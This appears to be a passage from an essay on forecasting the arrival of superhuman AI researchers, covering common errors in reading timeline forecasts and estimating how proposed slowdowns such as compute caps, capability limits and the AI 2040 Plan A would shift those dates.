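The AI 2027 scenario is faster than several of its authors expected. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* says that Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion had already moved to 2028 when the scenario came out, and that other team members had medians in the later 2020s or early 2030s. It suggests reading the scenario as roughly the 80th percentile for speed. Ord worries that many people will treat 2027 as a firm prediction and dismiss the authors' concerns if the year passes quietly.

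### Common mistakes in reading forecasts

People who seem to disagree may be forecasting different things. Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* gives a 25% chance that the gap between AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and AI that actually does half of them is under three years, and a 50% chance that it is under ten. By that estimate, someone who expects the capability in 2028 and someone who expects the change in employment in 2038 could both be right.

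News reports and conversations also tend to drop a forecast's conditions. Suppose a forecaster sees a 60% chance that a superhuman AI researcher arrives in 2027 if nobody slows down, and a 25% chance of a slowdown that would delay it past that year. The overall chance of arrival in 2027 is 0.75 × 60%, or 45%. The forecaster can truthfully say that arrival in 2027 is more likely than not without a slowdown, but less likely than not overall. If a slowdown then delays it, the conditional forecast was not wrong.

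Another mistake is to let evidence move a forecast in only one direction. A forecaster's probability today should equal the average of the probabilities they expect to hold after seeing new evidence. Suppose someone sees a 30% chance that AI research will be fully automated by some date, and a 40% chance that a coming report will show a large acceleration. If a large acceleration would raise their estimate to 60%, a report that doesn't show one has to lower it to 10%, because 0.4 × 60% + 0.6 × 10% = 30%. Anyone who would stay at 30% in the second case should already have a higher estimate.

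Mowshowitz suspects that many of November's changes were late corrections of this kind, since Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing the acceleration for months. Kokotajlo's own median moved later over 2025, but then in April he and his colleagues brought his date for an automated coder forward from late 2029 to mid-2028.

Lambert (2026), in *Where I stand on RSI*, gives a reason to discount sudden changes of view inside the AI companies. He argues that San Francisco's competitive AI culture amplifies any concern, and that the main risks people there warned about in 2023 and 2024 did not arrive on schedule. This is a fair point about the mood in the companies, but it doesn't account for measured progress.

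People also treat one company as if it were the whole field. METR found a much smaller acceleration across all developers than at Anthropic alone. Anthropic also has an interest in appearing to accelerate. invertedpassion (2026) points out in *Making sense of Recursive Self Improvement* that the company is about to sell shares to the public, but still thinks a crude form of self-improvement is under way. The fastest company is the right one to watch when forecasting the first superhuman AI researcher, but it is a poor guide to how far AI will spread through the economy or how many developers an agreement would have to cover.

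The forecasters are not independent of one another either. Lifland and colleagues name METR's report as the biggest single influence on their new dates. Häggström was already shortening his timelines when Christiano's interview led him to shorten them further (*Timelines are getting crazy short*, 2026). When forecasters update on the same evidence, their agreement provides much less support for shorter timelines than it would if each had found separate evidence.

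### How a slowdown would change the dates

In July, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), asking the US government to support an international effort to build tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development. They didn't ask for a pause, so the statement would not delay anything by itself. But it might shorten the time needed to arrange a slowdown, which would make the point of no return come later.

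Amodei's plan has three steps. First, outside evaluators would work inside each leading company with the same kind of access as employees. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Third, the governments of those countries would seek agreements with authoritarian governments. Anthropic has committed only to the first step. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes principles for legislation that Amodei has since proposed, including a speed limit meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement.

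If a superhuman AI researcher is a year away at twice the old pace of progress, a limit that restored the old pace would make it about two years away. The extra year is at the bottom of the range of delays that Amodei thinks would greatly reduce the risk. Evaluators would not delay anything directly, but without them nobody could tell whether competitors were keeping to the limit.

*OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman also back capability limits like those Pachocki proposed, with safeguards ready before each step up. If there were five steps before superintelligence and each took three extra months, the total delay would be 15 months. If researchers couldn't find adequate safeguards for one step, the delay would be indefinite.

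Kokotajlo also suggests limiting companies to using 20% of their compute for research and development, with the rest reserved for customers. Under Greenblatt's formula for research speed, a limit that halved a company's experiment compute would slow its research by about 27%. This would delay a milestone 12 months away by only about four months.

None of these delays can last much longer than the participants' lead over the best developer that refuses to take part. If that developer is six months behind and keeps up its pace, the others can delay for about six months. The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* stresses how hard it will be to get all the leading developers to agree on a method.

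*AI 2040: Plan A*, by Kokotajlo and his colleagues, proposes the largest delay. Under the plan, the United States and China would verify each other's compliance, AI development would pause at the level of top human experts in the mid-2030s, and superintelligence would arrive in 2040. They give this or something like it a 5% to 20% chance. Giving such a plan a 10% chance would move a forecaster's median only to their previous 56th percentile, but it would add more than a year to the average date for someone who otherwise expected superintelligence in 2028. The plan would also preserve people's influence if carried out.

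A slowdown could also leave less time if it collapsed. Companies would probably keep buying chips during the slowdown, and Kokotajlo thinks they might have ten or even a hundred times as much computation when racing resumed. By Greenblatt's formula, ten times as much experiment compute makes research 2.8 times as fast, so a final stretch that would have taken a year before the slowdown would take about four months. If the agreement broke down, Plan A would therefore require the countries to destroy any data centres built after it was made.
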